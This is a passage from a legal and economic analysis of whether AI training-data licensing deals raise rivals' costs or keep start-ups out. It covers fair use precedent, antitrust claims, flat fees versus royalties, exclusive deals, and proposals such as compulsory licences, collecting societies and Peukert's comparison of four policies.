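The price is the best test of whether a developer paid to raise rivals' costs, but it is the hardest to apply. An investigator would need the developer's own estimates of what the content was worth and how likely the developer was to lose in court. If OpenAI valued a publisher's archive and feed at $20 million, expected to save $10 million by avoiding a lawsuit and paid $60 million, it would need to explain the other $30 million.

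For Meta at least, the record favours the innocent explanation of its argument in court. In its reply brief, Meta (2025) argued that no market for AI training data should count under the fourth factor, and separately that no market for the plaintiffs' books was likely to form. If courts accepted the first argument, a start-up could rely on it as easily as Meta could. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California also found that Meta had given up trying to license books because this was harder than it had expected. A company that wanted to create a licensing market would have had a reason to keep trying.

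The theory also explains only some of the deals. Perplexity and ProRata have signed several, but as newcomers they have little to gain from making entry harder. Most recent contracts cover retrieval, so they are weak evidence that anyone must pay to train. The theory best fits OpenAI's deals of 2023 and 2024, because they clearly included training, and OpenAI had already trained successful models and had the most to lose from new competitors. Several of these deals were also widely publicised, though publishers like to announce their deals too, and OpenAI may have wanted to look respectable.

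### What antitrust law would require

A start-up that sued OpenAI for signing a licence would probably lose. American antitrust law prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. An ordinary non-exclusive licence restrains neither side, because the publisher can still license to others and the developer can compete as before. Lemley and Noti-Victor agree that antitrust law doesn't usually punish a business decision just because it gives a company an advantage.

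Even reverse payments aren't automatically illegal. According to the National Law Review, the Actavis ruling requires the FTC to prove that a settlement harms competition more than it helps. The U.S. Supreme Court made this easier by allowing a large, unexplained payment to serve as evidence that the patent was weak. A court might likewise be suspicious if a developer paid far more than a licence could be worth to it. But a developer can usually offer an explanation, such as better data, live access or lower legal costs.

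The start-up would also have to show harm to competition, not only to itself. Liebeler observed that the Supreme Court had moved away from allowing companies to recover for purely private injuries. *Anticompetitive Exclusion* (Krattenmaker and Salop, 1986) similarly tied raising rivals' costs to gaining "power over price". Besides proving that it had to pay more for data, the start-up would have to prove that the licence influenced a court, that the ruling raised rivals' costs, and that customers faced higher prices or worse products as a result.

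Alternatively, it could accuse OpenAI of attempting to monopolise the market. Under the definition Salop and Scheffman discuss, attempted monopolisation requires unreasonable conduct, a specific intent to monopolise and a dangerous probability of success. Intent would be hard to prove for the reasons already given, and so would a dangerous probability of success while several large developers are competing.

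A recent case about contact lenses shows how hard such claims can be to win. The retailer 1-800 Contacts sued Walgreens and other competitors for showing ads to people who searched for its name online. It settled with 14 of them, and each side agreed not to advertise on searches for the other's name. Customers who searched for 1-800 Contacts were less likely to learn that Walgreens was cheaper. The FTC found the agreements illegal, but the Second Circuit overturned its decision in 2021, partly because the settlements protected trademarks and saved legal costs. Hemphill and Hovenkamp think the court was wrong. But if an explicit agreement between competitors to advertise less can survive an antitrust challenge, a licence that leaves everyone free to compete should be more likely to survive one.

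An AI licence would be much easier to challenge if the publisher promised to refuse licences to the developer's competitors or to charge them more. Salop and Scheffman describe persuading suppliers to discriminate against rivals as a milder form of organising a boycott. An agreement among several large developers to start paying, so that start-ups would have to follow, would also be easier to challenge. In each case, an investigator could look for the restriction in the agreement itself, without having to guess why a developer paid for something it might have been able to use for free.

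## Whether licensing keeps smaller developers out

A large developer's licences can harm its rivals even if it never meant them to. If courts come to expect payment, licensing could keep small developers out of the market in four ways:

- A flat fee costs a company with few customers far more per customer than a company with many.
- An exclusive licence makes the data unavailable to everyone else at any price.
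- An owner may refuse to license a developer that competes with it, as Thomson Reuters refused Ross.
- The risk of a lawsuit may put off investors, even if nobody ever sues.

### Flat fees and royalties

Suppose a developer needs licences that cost a flat $300 million a year, not far from Meta's estimate that OpenAI was spending well over $230 million. That is 1% of revenue for a company that brings in $30 billion a year, but three times the revenue of one that brings in $100 million. If the smaller company spent half its revenue on running the service, it would need $600 million in revenue to cover the licences.

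Investors can pay such a bill for a while. *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry* (Abbott and Marar, 2026) lists what several start-ups had raised by March 2024. Cohere's $435 million would have covered the licences for about 17 months, with nothing left for staff or computers. Mistral's $553 million would have lasted about 22 months, and Anthropic's $5 billion more than 16 years. A flat fee of this size would keep out most start-ups but not the best-funded ones.

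Sellers don't have to charge everyone the same, though. Supplying an archive to one more customer costs a publisher very little, so $1 million from a start-up is better than nothing. The publisher might still refuse to offer a discount if it expected its large customers to demand one too.

A royalty that depends on use changes the result. Imagine that both companies earn one cent for each question they answer, and that rights holders charge a hundredth of a cent per answer. The large company answers three trillion questions a year and pays $300 million. The small one answers ten billion and pays $1 million. Each pays 1% of its revenue, but small changes in the terms can bring back the disadvantage:

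| Terms | Cost to the $30 billion company | Cost to the $100 million company |
|---|---|---|
| Flat fee of $300 million | 1% of revenue | 300% of revenue |
| Royalty of 0.01 cents per answer | 1% | 1% |
| Same royalty, with a minimum payment of $5 million | 1% | 5% |
| Same royalty, but the small company earns only 0.1 cents per answer | 1% | 10% |

The last row matters because many start-ups begin by giving their product away. A company with mostly free users answers many questions for each dollar it earns, so a share of revenue would suit it better than a fee per answer.

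Royalties are also easier to apply to retrieval than to training. A retrieval system can log every article it fetches, whereas a developer trains on an article once and can't tell which later answers depend on it. Amazon's deal with Reach and Bria's with American publishers both base payment on usage, so such terms are practical for at least some products.

### Paying before the first sale

OpenAI bought its news licences after it had a popular product and investors willing to put in more money. A newcomer that needs licences before it can start must pay for them without knowing whether its model will work.

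Paying for licences before training is expensive because most start-ups fail. If one in five succeeds and each has to spend $300 million on licences before it knows whether it will, investors spend $1.5 billion on licences for every success. A developer that can train first and pay later spends the $300 million only if it has something to sell.

Stigler defined a barrier to entry as a cost that newcomers bear and incumbents didn't. Licence fees for future models don't fit that definition, because OpenAI would owe them for its next model just as a start-up would for its first. The fees that early developers avoided on their past models could fit it, depending on how much those developers end up paying in damages.

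Suppose a newcomer must pay $900 million for licences before it launches, and an early developer has a 30% chance of owing $3 billion for copying the same works. The early developer's expected cost is also $900 million, so the licence fees would not be a barrier by Stigler's definition. If a court excused the early copying because no licensing market existed at the time, the whole $900 million would be a barrier. Anthropic's settlement over piracy shows that early copying can be costly.

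Early developers' legal exposure shrinks over time because a copyright owner has three years to sue. Many courts start counting only when the owner discovers the copying or should have, but claims over the oldest models will still gradually expire. A developer that pays full damages for its past copying also keeps the users, income and experience it gained in the meantime, unless a court orders it to stop using the model. Those advantages might count as a barrier to entry under Bain's definition, but they would not under Stigler's.

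### Exclusive deals and unequal terms

The legal scholar Kristelia García argues that licensing deals are building "data moats" around the leading developers. She expects good human writing to become scarcer as AI-generated text spreads across the web. Models that train mainly on other models' output tend to get worse, so archives from before about 2022 become more valuable. Large developers buy exclusive access to them, and start-ups have to train on what is left.

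García adds that a start-up can't match a large developer's offer because it can't bid hundreds of millions of dollars and usually has no advanced AI tools to offer as part of the payment. OpenAI offered such tools in its deals with News Corp and Axios.

García's argument depends heavily on exclusivity, which the known deals mostly lack. She describes OpenAI's agreements with Reddit, the Associated Press and News Corp as exclusive, but all three companies have also licensed content to another large developer. Her remaining claim is that start-ups can't afford the price, which would keep them out only if most good data were expensive, not just the content of a few famous newspapers.

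Christian Peukert, who studies the economics of copyright, argues that volume discounts, early access and other preferential terms can have a similar effect to exclusive deals. For example, a publisher might grant a non-exclusive license to its archive to a large developer with 500 million users for $20 million, and to a start-up with five million users for $2 million. The start-up pays a tenth as much in total but ten times as much per user. Because both contracts are secret, it may never learn that it is paying more per user.

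Peukert also stresses that data loses value with age, so one good archive doesn't protect a developer for long. In a field experiment, he and his colleagues found that personalised news recommendations stopped attracting extra clicks after a day and a half without new data on the reader's clicks. Articles probably lose value more slowly than click records, but a chatbot that answers questions about the news needs a constant supply of new stories, and a start-up would have to keep paying for them.

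Peukert expects the unequal terms to reinforce themselves. Better data attracts more users, whose behaviour provides more data, while writers who feel exploited put their work behind paywalls that only large developers can afford. He discloses that he belongs to two German collecting societies as a rights holder, and that companies including Google have supported his research with money or data. He gives no figures on what start-ups pay, though these would be the most important evidence for his argument.

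### How much one owner's data is worth

Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). Sag and Peter Yu calculated that the New York Times would need about 316,000 years to write that much. At that rate, roughly 47 million tokens a year, everything the newspaper has published since 1851 would come to about eight billion tokens, or around 0.05% of Llama 3's training data.

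By this calculation, exclusive deals look less dangerous. If OpenAI bought sole rights to the archive, a start-up would lose a tiny part of the text it could train on. Good journalism may be more useful for training, per token, than an average web page, but even if it were a hundred times more useful, many other sources could make up the difference.

By the same calculation, a general duty to license would cost far more. A developer couldn't satisfy it by signing with a few large publishers, because they don't own enough text. At HarperCollins's price of $5,000 a title, and with about 100,000 tokens in a typical book, 15 trillion tokens would cost $750 billion. Forum posts would be cheaper, but a developer would still have to find the people who wrote them.

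Sag concludes that licences can never replace fair use for the largest language models. If he is right, a general duty to license would stop everyone, not only start-ups, from building new models at that scale. Large developers would still have advantages that a start-up would lack. They could keep selling the models they had already trained, if courts let them, and some own platforms full of users' writing.

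### The case that data is no barrier

Abbott and Marar think the fear of data monopolies is mistaken. They work at the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University that generally favours free markets. In their view, the cost of data is an ordinary business expense, and an entry cost counts as a barrier only if it leaves consumers worse off than the government's remedy would. They borrow Geoffrey Manne and Dirk Auer's argument that if having better data is a barrier because it improves the product, then so is any other improvement.

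Their evidence is mostly about who has entered the market. In September 2023 OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of its rivals. By November 2024, 17 laboratories had produced models that beat the original GPT-4 on a popular ranking. Google had far more user data than OpenAI and still fell behind it in chatbots. Midjourney succeeded in images and Runway in video without the data a large company holds.

Usage is much more concentrated than the list of capable models suggests. Abbott and Marar cite estimates that in December 2025 ChatGPT had 61.3% of the chatbot market, Google's Gemini had 14.6% and Microsoft's Copilot had 12.6%. Squaring and adding those three shares gives about 4,100, and under American merger guidelines a market above 1,800 is highly concentrated. Copilot runs on OpenAI's models, so OpenAI's technology served nearly three-quarters of the market. That share had fallen by less than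 one percentage point in three months.

These figures show that many companies could build a good model but few could win a large share of users. Brand recognition, distribution and computing power could all explain that. Licensing does not explain OpenAI's lead well, because ChatGPT was already dominant when the company had signed only one or two news deals.

The bigger weakness in Abbott and Marar's argument is that nearly all of these companies entered while they could train on the open web without paying. Their success shows that data was no barrier when it was free, but it is weak evidence of what would happen if courts required licences.

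Abbott and Marar also point to free datasets such as Common Crawl, with 50 billion web pages, and the Pile, an 825-gigabyte collection of text. But downloading a copyrighted work from such a dataset does not give a developer permission to train on it. The Pile originally included a large collection of pirated books. If courts reject fair use, a start-up that relies on these datasets will face the same claims as one that did its own web scraping.

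The economic argument that needing to raise capital is no barrier to start-ups applies where capital markets work well and uncertainty is low. Uncertainty about fair use is high, so by that test the need for capital could still keep start-ups out.

### Computing costs, open text and open models

Licences have so far been a small part of a leading developer's costs. The research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024. Licences at $230 million a year would be about 3% of that. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, which supports fair use for training, put the market for training-data licences at $2.5 billion, about a third of OpenAI's computing bill.

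A flat licence fee matters more as computing gets cheaper. Another $300 million for licences would seldom decide whether a newcomer spending billions on computing entered the market, but some newcomers spend much less. In late 2024 the Chinese start-up DeepSeek released a model that could match leading American chatbots, and *Fair Use and the Origin of AI Training* recounts that the company said it had used only a fraction of the specialised chips its rivals needed. DeepSeek put the cost of the final training run at about $5.6 million, not counting earlier research and experiments. A $300 million licence bill would be more than 50 times that.

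A developer can avoid licence fees by training only on text that is out of copyright or that its owners have released for anyone to use. In June 2025 a group that included the non-profit laboratory EleutherAI published the Common Pile, eight terabytes of such text from 30 sources, including old books, government documents, scientific papers and computer code. To test the data, the group trained two small Comma models, one on one trillion tokens and the other on two trillion.

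Comma performed about as well as Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size, which had used similar amounts of computing. It did relatively well on tests of knowledge and coding, and worse on some tests of everyday common sense. But Meta had released Llama 2 two years earlier, and Qwen3, a model of similar size that Alibaba trained on 36 trillion tokens, did much better. Open text is enough to train a useful small model, but no leading model is known to have relied on it alone.

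Smaller developers can also enter the market by building on open-weight models. Developers such as Meta and DeepSeek publish their models' weights, so a start-up can download a finished model and adapt it with much less data than training one from scratch would take. Perplexity built its search product partly on Meta's Llama. Abbott and Marar treat such releases as evidence that large companies sometimes want to make entry cheaper, since Meta benefits when outside developers build on its technology.

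A start-up that relies on open-weight models depends on other companies continuing to publish them. If Meta had to pay for licences, it might want to charge for its models. Copyright owners could also argue that the weights themselves contain copies of their work, in which case a start-up that downloads them might be liable too. Open-weight models also don't supply current news. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, told the court that training ChatGPT's models was probably fair use but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably isn't. If courts agree, a start-up with a free model would still need licences for retrieval.

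### Where a few owners hold the data

General-purpose models can lose any one source of text without much harm. An owner's refusal to license its data matters more for music generators and legal-research tools because they depend on fewer owners.

| | General-purpose text | Music | Legal research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the important data | Millions of owners | Three major labels, along with music publishers | Court opinions are free; Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis own leading sets of editorial notes |
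| Can a start-up do without one owner? | Usually | With difficulty, if it wants well-known songs | Yes, if it can write its own notes |
| Most likely obstacle | The number of owners, and legal risk | The price, or a refusal | A refusal by a competitor |

Licensing is more practical in music because a start-up needs far fewer contracts. Suno and Udio both got licences, though only after the labels sued them. But a label that owns a large share of popular recordings can ask a high price, or keep a start-up waiting for years.

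Legal research seems to be the clearest case of exclusion, since Thomson Reuters sold its own AI search tool and refused to license its headnotes to Ross, a rival. American antitrust law rarely forces a company to deal with a competitor. The main exception covers a company that ends a profitable arrangement to harm a rival, but Thomson Reuters never had such an arrangement with Ross. The Phoenix Center (2025), a law-and-economics research group that supported Thomson Reuters, argued that copyright owners may choose which markets to sell in and that a refusal "is no excuse for theft".

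Even so, start-ups have entered legal research. Six developers that filed together as Next-Generation Legal Research and Technology Platforms (2025) told the Third Circuit that a few incumbents had long dominated a stagnant market. They also quoted Thomson Reuters' chief executive, who had told analysts that "a bunch of startups" had helped to bring in "a new era of competition". He said this after Judge Bibas had ruled against Ross, so Ross's rivals evidently found ways to compete without the headnotes.

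Refusals to license may become more common as developers and content owners merge. García points to xAI's purchase of Twitter and Meta's $14 billion investment in Scale AI, which prepares training data. She describes what could happen if a streaming service teamed up with an AI developer. The service's exclusive films would attract viewers, whose viewing habits would provide data to improve the AI, which would in turn make the service more attractive. A rival developer could not buy the films or the data. García predicts this "digital enclosure loop" but gives no example of a complete one. Still, the owner in her scenario would have a real motive to refuse a license, which an ordinary newspaper publisher lacks.

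### What start-ups and investors told the courts

Legal risk can keep a start-up out even if every copyright owner is willing to sell it a license, because a judgment that a large developer could survive might destroy the start-up. Suppose an investor can pay $50 million for a stake that has a 20% chance of being worth $400 million and is otherwise worthless. The stake is worth $80 million on average. If there is a 30% chance that a copyright judgment would destroy the company after it succeeds, the average falls to $56 million and the investment still makes sense. At 40%, the average falls to $48 million, which is less than the price of the stake, so the investor doesn't buy it.

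The six legal-research developers said that many companies like them are small and can't easily defend even a meritless lawsuit. They blamed Thomson Reuters' suit for shutting Ross down. García thinks a case as long as the one over Google Books would put a start-up out of business. But Suno raised $250 million at a valuation of about $2.45 billion in November 2025, while the major labels were suing it. Investors will evidently accept a serious copyright risk if the product is popular enough, though they may be more cautious with less successful start-ups.

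In the Ross appeal, the Foundation for American Innovation (2025), a technology policy group, gave the court an example of how training licences could favour incumbents. In it, two engineers want to adapt a model using the scientific and news articles relevant to their product. They must seek dozens of permissions with incompatible terms and probably give up, while a company with a licensing department goes ahead. The example is plausible but hypothetical, and it assumes that no intermediary sells the permissions as a package.

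Ten outside briefs supported Ross and 12 supported Thomson Reuters. LawNext's *Film Studios, News Media and Even Competitor LexisNexis* (2025) reported that the 12 included one from LexisNexis, Thomson Reuters' main competitor. LexisNexis also sells editorial summaries, so a ruling that stopped start-ups from training on such summaries would help both incumbents. Its brief fits the theory of raising rivals' costs, but LexisNexis would have wanted the same ruling even if its only concern were its own copyrights.

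Start-ups and their investors were on both sides of the OpenAI case, in which outsiders had filed 56 briefs by 6 November 2026. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) lists OpenAI's supporters as including Midjourney, Runway, the investment firm Khosla Ventures and Engine, which lobbies for start-ups. Khosla was an early investor in OpenAI, and Midjourney and Runway face copyright lawsuits themselves. The venture capitalist Michael Moritz supported neither side. *Amicus briefs pile up on summary judgment in the OpenAI cases* (PayAuthors, 2026) reports that other AI start-ups backed the authors and publishers.

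A start-up that has already paid for licensed data may have a commercial reason to support the authors. It competes at a disadvantage against companies that trained for free, and a ruling against OpenAI would raise those companies' costs. The Open Markets Institute made a related argument for the news publishers, telling Stein that OpenAI's unlicensed copying is itself a competition problem (Kang, *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation*, 2026). Whether a payment rule helps or hurts a small developer therefore depends partly on whether it has already paid for data.

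Economists disagreed too. Joseph Stiglitz, a Nobel laureate in economics, joined a brief for the plaintiffs, while OpenAI quoted Joshua Gans, an economist who studies innovation, as a supporter. Sag (2026) formally supported neither side in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, but argued that licensing at the scale of the internet is impossible and that licences bought for access or to avoid a lawsuit don't prove that a wider market exists.

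Start-ups' own records would be better evidence of how many of them licensing would exclude. These could show how many asked for a licence, what price they were quoted, and whether they then bought it, changed their product or gave up. The number of briefs on each side doesn't show how many would be excluded. A survey that covered failed companies as well as surviving ones could start to separate the effect of licence costs from the effects of computing costs and difficulty finding customers.

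### What an exclusive dealing claim must prove

A start-up that couldn't buy data because of someone else's exclusive licence could sue under antitrust law. The Clayton Act has a section on exclusive dealing, but it covers only goods, so a claim about data would normally rely on the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute. The start-up would generally have to show that:

1. the contract is exclusive, either in its terms or in practice;
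2. there is a definable market in which the exclusivity matters;
3. the contract closes off a substantial share of that market, often 40% or more, though a monopolist can break the law with less;
4. it lasts long enough, and is hard enough to end, that rivals can't simply wait for it to expire;
5. the harm to competition outweighs benefits such as a more reliable supply.

In 1961, in the leading case on exclusive contracts, the U.S. Supreme Court considered a contract that required an electric company in Tampa, Florida, to buy all the coal for a new power station from one supplier for 20 years. The contract was long, but it covered less than 1% of the coal in the relevant market, and the Court upheld it.

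A start-up's challenge to an exclusive licence for the New York Times archive would probably fail the same way if the market were all text suitable for training. The start-up would have a better chance with a narrower market, such as up-to-date financial news in English, where News Corp and a few others supply much of the best material. A case about music would be easier still, because Universal alone has roughly 30% of the recorded-music market, and exclusive licences from two of the three major labels could cover more than 40% of it. The start-up would still have to persuade the court that other data couldn't replace the data it had lost access to.

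Abbott and Marar think existing antitrust law can deal with any such contract after it appears. García thinks enforcement would come too late. Her example is the FTC's case against Meta over its purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp. The FTC filed it in 2020, six years after the second purchase, and Meta won in November 2025, partly because the market had changed so much by then. A start-up that couldn't get training data would be unlikely to survive such a wait.

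No competition authority is known to have brought an exclusive dealing case over AI training data. The closest public case is the European Commission's investigation of Google, opened in December 2025. The Commission is examining whether Google puts rival developers at a disadvantage by giving itself privileged access to publishers' articles and YouTube videos for its AI products. YouTube's terms bar those rivals from training on its videos, while Google can use them itself. The investigation concerns content that Google controls through its own services, not content it has licensed from a publisher.

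## Ways to limit the effects on precedent and entry

Antitrust cases are slow, so most proposals aim to prevent harm to competition rather than punish it. Some would stop one developer's licences from weakening another's fair use defence. Others would keep licence terms affordable for small developers, on the assumption that developers will have to pay. The two aims can conflict, because a scheme that makes licences easy to buy also helps rights holders prove that a licensing market exists.

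### Giving licences less weight in court

Lemley and Noti-Victor want judges to give licensing deals little weight when a use is highly transformative. Judges Alsup and Chhabria already did this in 2025, so for general-purpose models the main remaining step is for an appeals court to confirm this approach. It would help developers without licences, but rights holders could lose fees.

The proposal's main weakness is that small companies may be less likely to qualify. A start-up often builds a specialised product, which is more likely to compete with the works it was trained on. The Third Circuit found Ross's use barely transformative, so the rule wouldn't have protected Ross. OpenAI's general-purpose models have a much better chance of qualifying, so the rule could protect OpenAI more reliably than the start-ups that Lemley and Noti-Victor want to help.

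They also want judges to disregard deals that may have come from anticompetitive acquiescence. But a judge would need to know why each developer signed, and contracts seldom reveal that. A simpler rule would ignore motives. American evidence law already stops people from using a settlement offer to prove the disputed claim, which lets both sides negotiate without weakening their positions. Congress could extend similar protection to licences. The drawback is that courts would also ignore licences that developers bought because they valued the permission.

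### Reviewing settlements

In an ordinary lawsuit, the two sides can usually settle and drop the case without a judge's approval. Lemley and Noti-Victor want judges to check settlements for harm to outsiders, especially in intellectual property cases and in cases between competitors. A judge who saw a risk could invite other companies to comment. Judges already check that class settlements are fair to absent class members, and that the government's antitrust settlements serve the public interest.

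Warner's settlements with Suno and Udio would be obvious candidates for review, since both led to licences. Other AI music companies could have told the judge how those licences would affect them. But review would have delayed the deals, and a start-up that is running out of money may not be able to wait. Warner and the start-ups would also have had to disclose their terms and risk a refusal.

The strongest objection to court review of settlements is that it would miss most deals. Developers signed nearly all the known licences without a lawsuit, and Lemley and Noti-Victor accept that courts have no power to approve those. Strict review might also encourage companies to sign before anyone sues. A judge who blocks a settlement can't know how the case will end. Rejecting the Google Books settlement led to a ruling that helped later developers, but another case might lead to a ruling against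 the developer, as Ross's did.

### If all training were free

If the Supreme Court held that training on any lawfully obtained work was fair use, training licences would stop mattering as evidence, and a start-up could train on the open web as freely as Google. But the start-up still couldn't train on data it couldn't access, because fair use doesn't require anyone to provide a copy.

If published text were free for everyone, a company's private data would be one of the few inputs its rivals couldn't copy. Google has YouTube and its search records, Meta has years of its users' posts, and OpenAI has the questions people ask ChatGPT. In June 2025 the social network X changed its terms to stop outsiders from training on its posts, which its owner, xAI, uses for its Grok models.

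The ruling still wouldn't necessarily favour incumbents overall. They would have the same private data under a rule that required payment, and start-ups would then also have to pay for published text. Google's early struggle to catch up with ChatGPT also showed that private data isn't decisive.

A fair use ruling would help start-ups less if publishers responded by putting more work behind paywalls and blocking more crawlers. In the earlier example, ten developers each paid a newspaper $19 million for access and $1 million for permission to train. The ruling would save a start-up only the $1 million.

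Opening up private data would take a different kind of remedy, because a fair use ruling could not order a company to share it. In September 2025, the judge in the Google search antitrust case ordered the company to share parts of its search index and some user data with qualified competitors.

### How photographers reacted to unpaid training

Free training might also reduce the supply of new work. *Strategic Behavior and AI Training Data* (Peukert, Abeillon and colleagues, 2024) studied a natural experiment at Unsplash, a website where photographers give away their pictures. In 2020 Unsplash released 25,000 images for commercial use in AI, and the paper compared photographers whose work was included with those whose work wasn't.

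Uploads fell by roughly 20%, and the new pictures were less novel and less varied. *The economics of copyright and AI* (Peukert, 2025), a study for the European Parliament, reports similar results from three other studies of image platforms. In the first, output fell by 21% on a platform that had used contributors' material for training but stayed steady on another. In the second, contributions fell on a site that introduced generative AI and rose on a competitor that banned it. In the third, the number of images made without AI fell by about 20% after a site began to accept AI-generated ones.

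The Unsplash result is the most useful of these for copyright policy because it isolates the effect of using pictures as training data. On the site that began to accept AI-generated images, photographers also faced new competition, which could have discouraged them even if nobody had trained on their work.

But Unsplash photographers let anyone use their pictures for free, so they weren't reacting to lost sales on the site. Some may have objected to AI, and some may have posted their new pictures elsewhere. The experiment also didn't test whether payment would have brought them back. It is reasonable evidence that unpaid training can discourage people from contributing to a website, but weak evidence that a newspaper would respond by publishing 20% fewer articles.

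### Compulsory licences

García proposes a compulsory licence, like the one for streamed songs, that applies only after an exclusive deal. A publisher could sell exclusive rights for about six months. After that, any developer could get the same content at an official rate, perhaps set by the Copyright Royalty Board, which already sets rates for other compulsory licences in the United States.

García would deliberately set the rate at a level owners dislike. Economists call this a penalty default, a fallback unattractive enough that people prefer to negotiate their own terms. Suppose a publisher could sell non-exclusive licences for $10 million each, and the official rate were $5 million. An exclusive deal would bring in more at first, but after six months every other developer could get a licence for half the usual price. The publisher could avoid this by selling non-exclusive licences from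 the start.

Start-ups would gain from the licence if exclusive deals were common. The publisher would lose the premium it could charge for exclusivity, and the large developer would lose its protection from rivals. But few known deals are exclusive, so the licence would seldom apply. It also wouldn't have helped Ross, because Thomson Reuters had kept its headnotes for itself rather than selling exclusive rights to them.

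The proposal also doesn't specify when the six months would begin. If they began when the contract was signed, a start-up could eventually get each day's news as it came out. If each article had its own six-month period, the start-up would always be six months behind, which would make the licence nearly useless for answering questions about current events.

Peukert would go further and offer every qualified developer a licence on the same published terms, whether or not anyone had signed an exclusive deal. A public authority or collecting body would grant one licence for copyrighted material on the web, and a separate body would review the fee. Large developers would pay more in total. Start-ups would not have to negotiate with thousands of owners, and small creators would be paid. But owners would lose the right to refuse or hold out for a better price.

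One objection to a statutory licence is that it would discourage private negotiation. Peukert replies that a patchwork of exclusive deals would be worse. In the United States, a bigger problem is that the licence could charge developers for uses that fair use may already allow for free. Congress would then be making every developer pay, which critics of selective licensing fear courts will do by accident. Officials can also set the rate too high, as they did when small online radio stations couldn't afford their royalties.

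A more cautious proposal would create a fallback licence only for content that meets three conditions:

1. The content is demonstrably valuable for training AI.
2. Its producer earns so little that, without payment, the sensible choice would be to stop publishing it openly.
3. The producer and developers can't reach a deal themselves, because negotiating costs too much or one side has too little bargaining power.

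A specialist forum losing its readers to AI answers might qualify for the scheme. The New York Times would not, because it has other income and would keep publishing without AI fees. Producers could leave the scheme and negotiate for themselves, so the official price would act as a minimum. Fair use would still apply to everything outside the scheme.

This scheme would mainly help small publishers, which most licensing deals leave out. Developers would pay, but would keep access to material that might otherwise disappear. It would do little for a start-up that wants a famous newspaper's archive. Somebody would also have to decide which websites are close to giving up publishing, and their owners would have a reason to exaggerate. The price would have to be high enough to keep producers in the scheme and low enough that developers would still buy the content.

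### Collective licences and marketplaces

A collecting society sells one licence that covers many owners' works and divides the income among them. Peukert notes that the Copyright Clearance Center in the United States, the Copyright Agency in Australia and VG WORT in Germany have started to offer licences that cover AI. These licences are voluntary, so they cover only the works of owners who join.

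A marketplace usually lets each owner set a price, and the buyer pays for what it uses. TollBit, an American start-up, lets publishers charge AI companies for each page their bots read and adds its own fee to the buyer's bill. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for about a fifth of all websites, began testing a similar system in July 2025. Like other usage fees, these per-page charges suit retrieval better than training.

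The fixed cost of paying small owners matters more to them than percentage fees. If a collecting society takes 10%, a blogger who has earned $20 gets $18. But if confirming the blogger's identity and sending the money costs the society $25, the payment isn't worth making. Unclear ownership adds to the cost. The number of songwriters and publishers with a share in each song has tripled in 60 years, and European libraries have found that getting permission to digitise a work can cost 20 to 50 times as much as digitising it.

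The owner of a marketplace may also be one of its customers. Microsoft runs a marketplace where publishers sell content for use in AI answers, and it buys content there for its Copilot assistant. Microsoft could learn what rival developers were buying and how much they paid. If a start-up suddenly bought thousands of articles on tax law, Microsoft might guess what the start-up was building. It could also charge its rivals higher fees, or favour publishers that gave it better terms for Copilot. There is no public evidence that Microsoft has done any of this, but publishers and start-ups would have trouble detecting it.

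Duties like those imposed on American music licensing bodies would protect a start-up that had to buy content through a competitor's marketplace. Under antitrust agreements with the government that date from 1941, ASCAP and BMI have to license anyone who asks, and a federal judge sets the fee if the two sides can't agree. Radio broadcasters set up BMI in 1939 because they thought ASCAP, its older rival, charged too much, and they owned it until investors bought it in 2024. During that time, buyers of music controlled one of its main sellers.

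Even a well-run marketplace could weaken the fair use defence of developers that don't use it, as the Copyright Clearance Center's licences weakened Texaco's. If start-ups can license forum posts for $10,000, one that can't afford the licence has a weaker defence for using the posts without it.

### Dividing the money

The most common objection to collective payment for training is that nobody can trace a model's answer to the works it was trained on, because every work adjusts the same weights. A researcher could train one model with a particular book and another without it, but the difference would usually be too small to measure, and training a large model twice is very expensive.

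A collecting society would have to use a rougher method, such as counting words. Suppose it collected $2 billion a year. Sag and Yu estimate that everything the New York Times has published comes to around 0.05% of Llama 3's training data, so the newspaper would get about $1 million a year. Amazon pays the Times $20–25 million a year, although that also covers summaries and excerpts. The Times would therefore have a strong reason to stay out of a voluntary scheme and to oppose a compulsory one.

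Measuring the value of whole categories is more practical. Peukert suggests making developers disclose how they use data, and testing how models perform without a particular type of data. The tests might show that news deserves a higher rate than product reviews, but not which newspaper deserves more. He also argues that payment should encourage new works, since paying for old ones doesn't create more of them. On that view, exact tracing matters less than whether the money reaches people who are still producing work.

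Licence fees go to the rights holder, who may not be the author, according to a study described in Rijo (2026), *AI licensing fees may bypass creators, University of Amsterdam paper argues*. The study considers levies on AI, as well as rights to payment that authors would keep after signing a contract with a publisher.

### Comparing four policies

In his study for the European Parliament, Peukert used an economic model to compare a statutory licence with three alternatives: a market in which developers need each owner's permission, an exception that makes all training free, and the same exception with a right to opt out. In the model, the value of AI depends on how many existing works developers can use and whether enough new ones keep arriving:

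*A* = σᵞ × *S* × μᵐ

where *A* measures how much users would pay for AI, *S* is the stock of existing works and σ is the share of them that developers may use. New works as a fraction of the number needed to keep AI up to date are represented by μ, which can't exceed 1. The exponents γ and *m* determine how much it matters if works are missing or out of date.

For example, if owners withdraw a fifth of all works and γ is 2, the value of AI falls by 36%. If creators then produce only 80% of the new works needed and *m* is 1, it falls by another fifth, to about half its original level.

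Peukert assumes that creators produce less when nobody pays them for the use of their work in training, and that royalties can restore their output. The royalty is a percentage of developers' sales. Under the statutory licence, an authority sets it just high enough to keep AI up to date. Peukert then adds up the benefits to users, developers and creators, and subtracts the costs of administration and of producing the extra work.

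| Policy | What developers may train on | Payment | Net benefit per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statutory licence | All works | Set by an authority | $98.8 billion |
| Licensing market, with equal bargaining power | Works that owners agree to license | Negotiated | $84.6 billion |
| Exception | All works | None | $79.8 billion |
| Exception with opt-out | Works that owners haven't withdrawn | None | $73.9 billion |

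Users get nearly all the benefit of the statutory licence, $96.7 billion, compared with $54.9 billion in the licensing market. The statutory licence pays creators about $2.2 billion, which only just covers the cost of the extra work, whereas the market leaves them with $32.2 billion. Rights holders who expect to negotiate well therefore have good reason to oppose the statutory licence, even though it ranks first among the policies.

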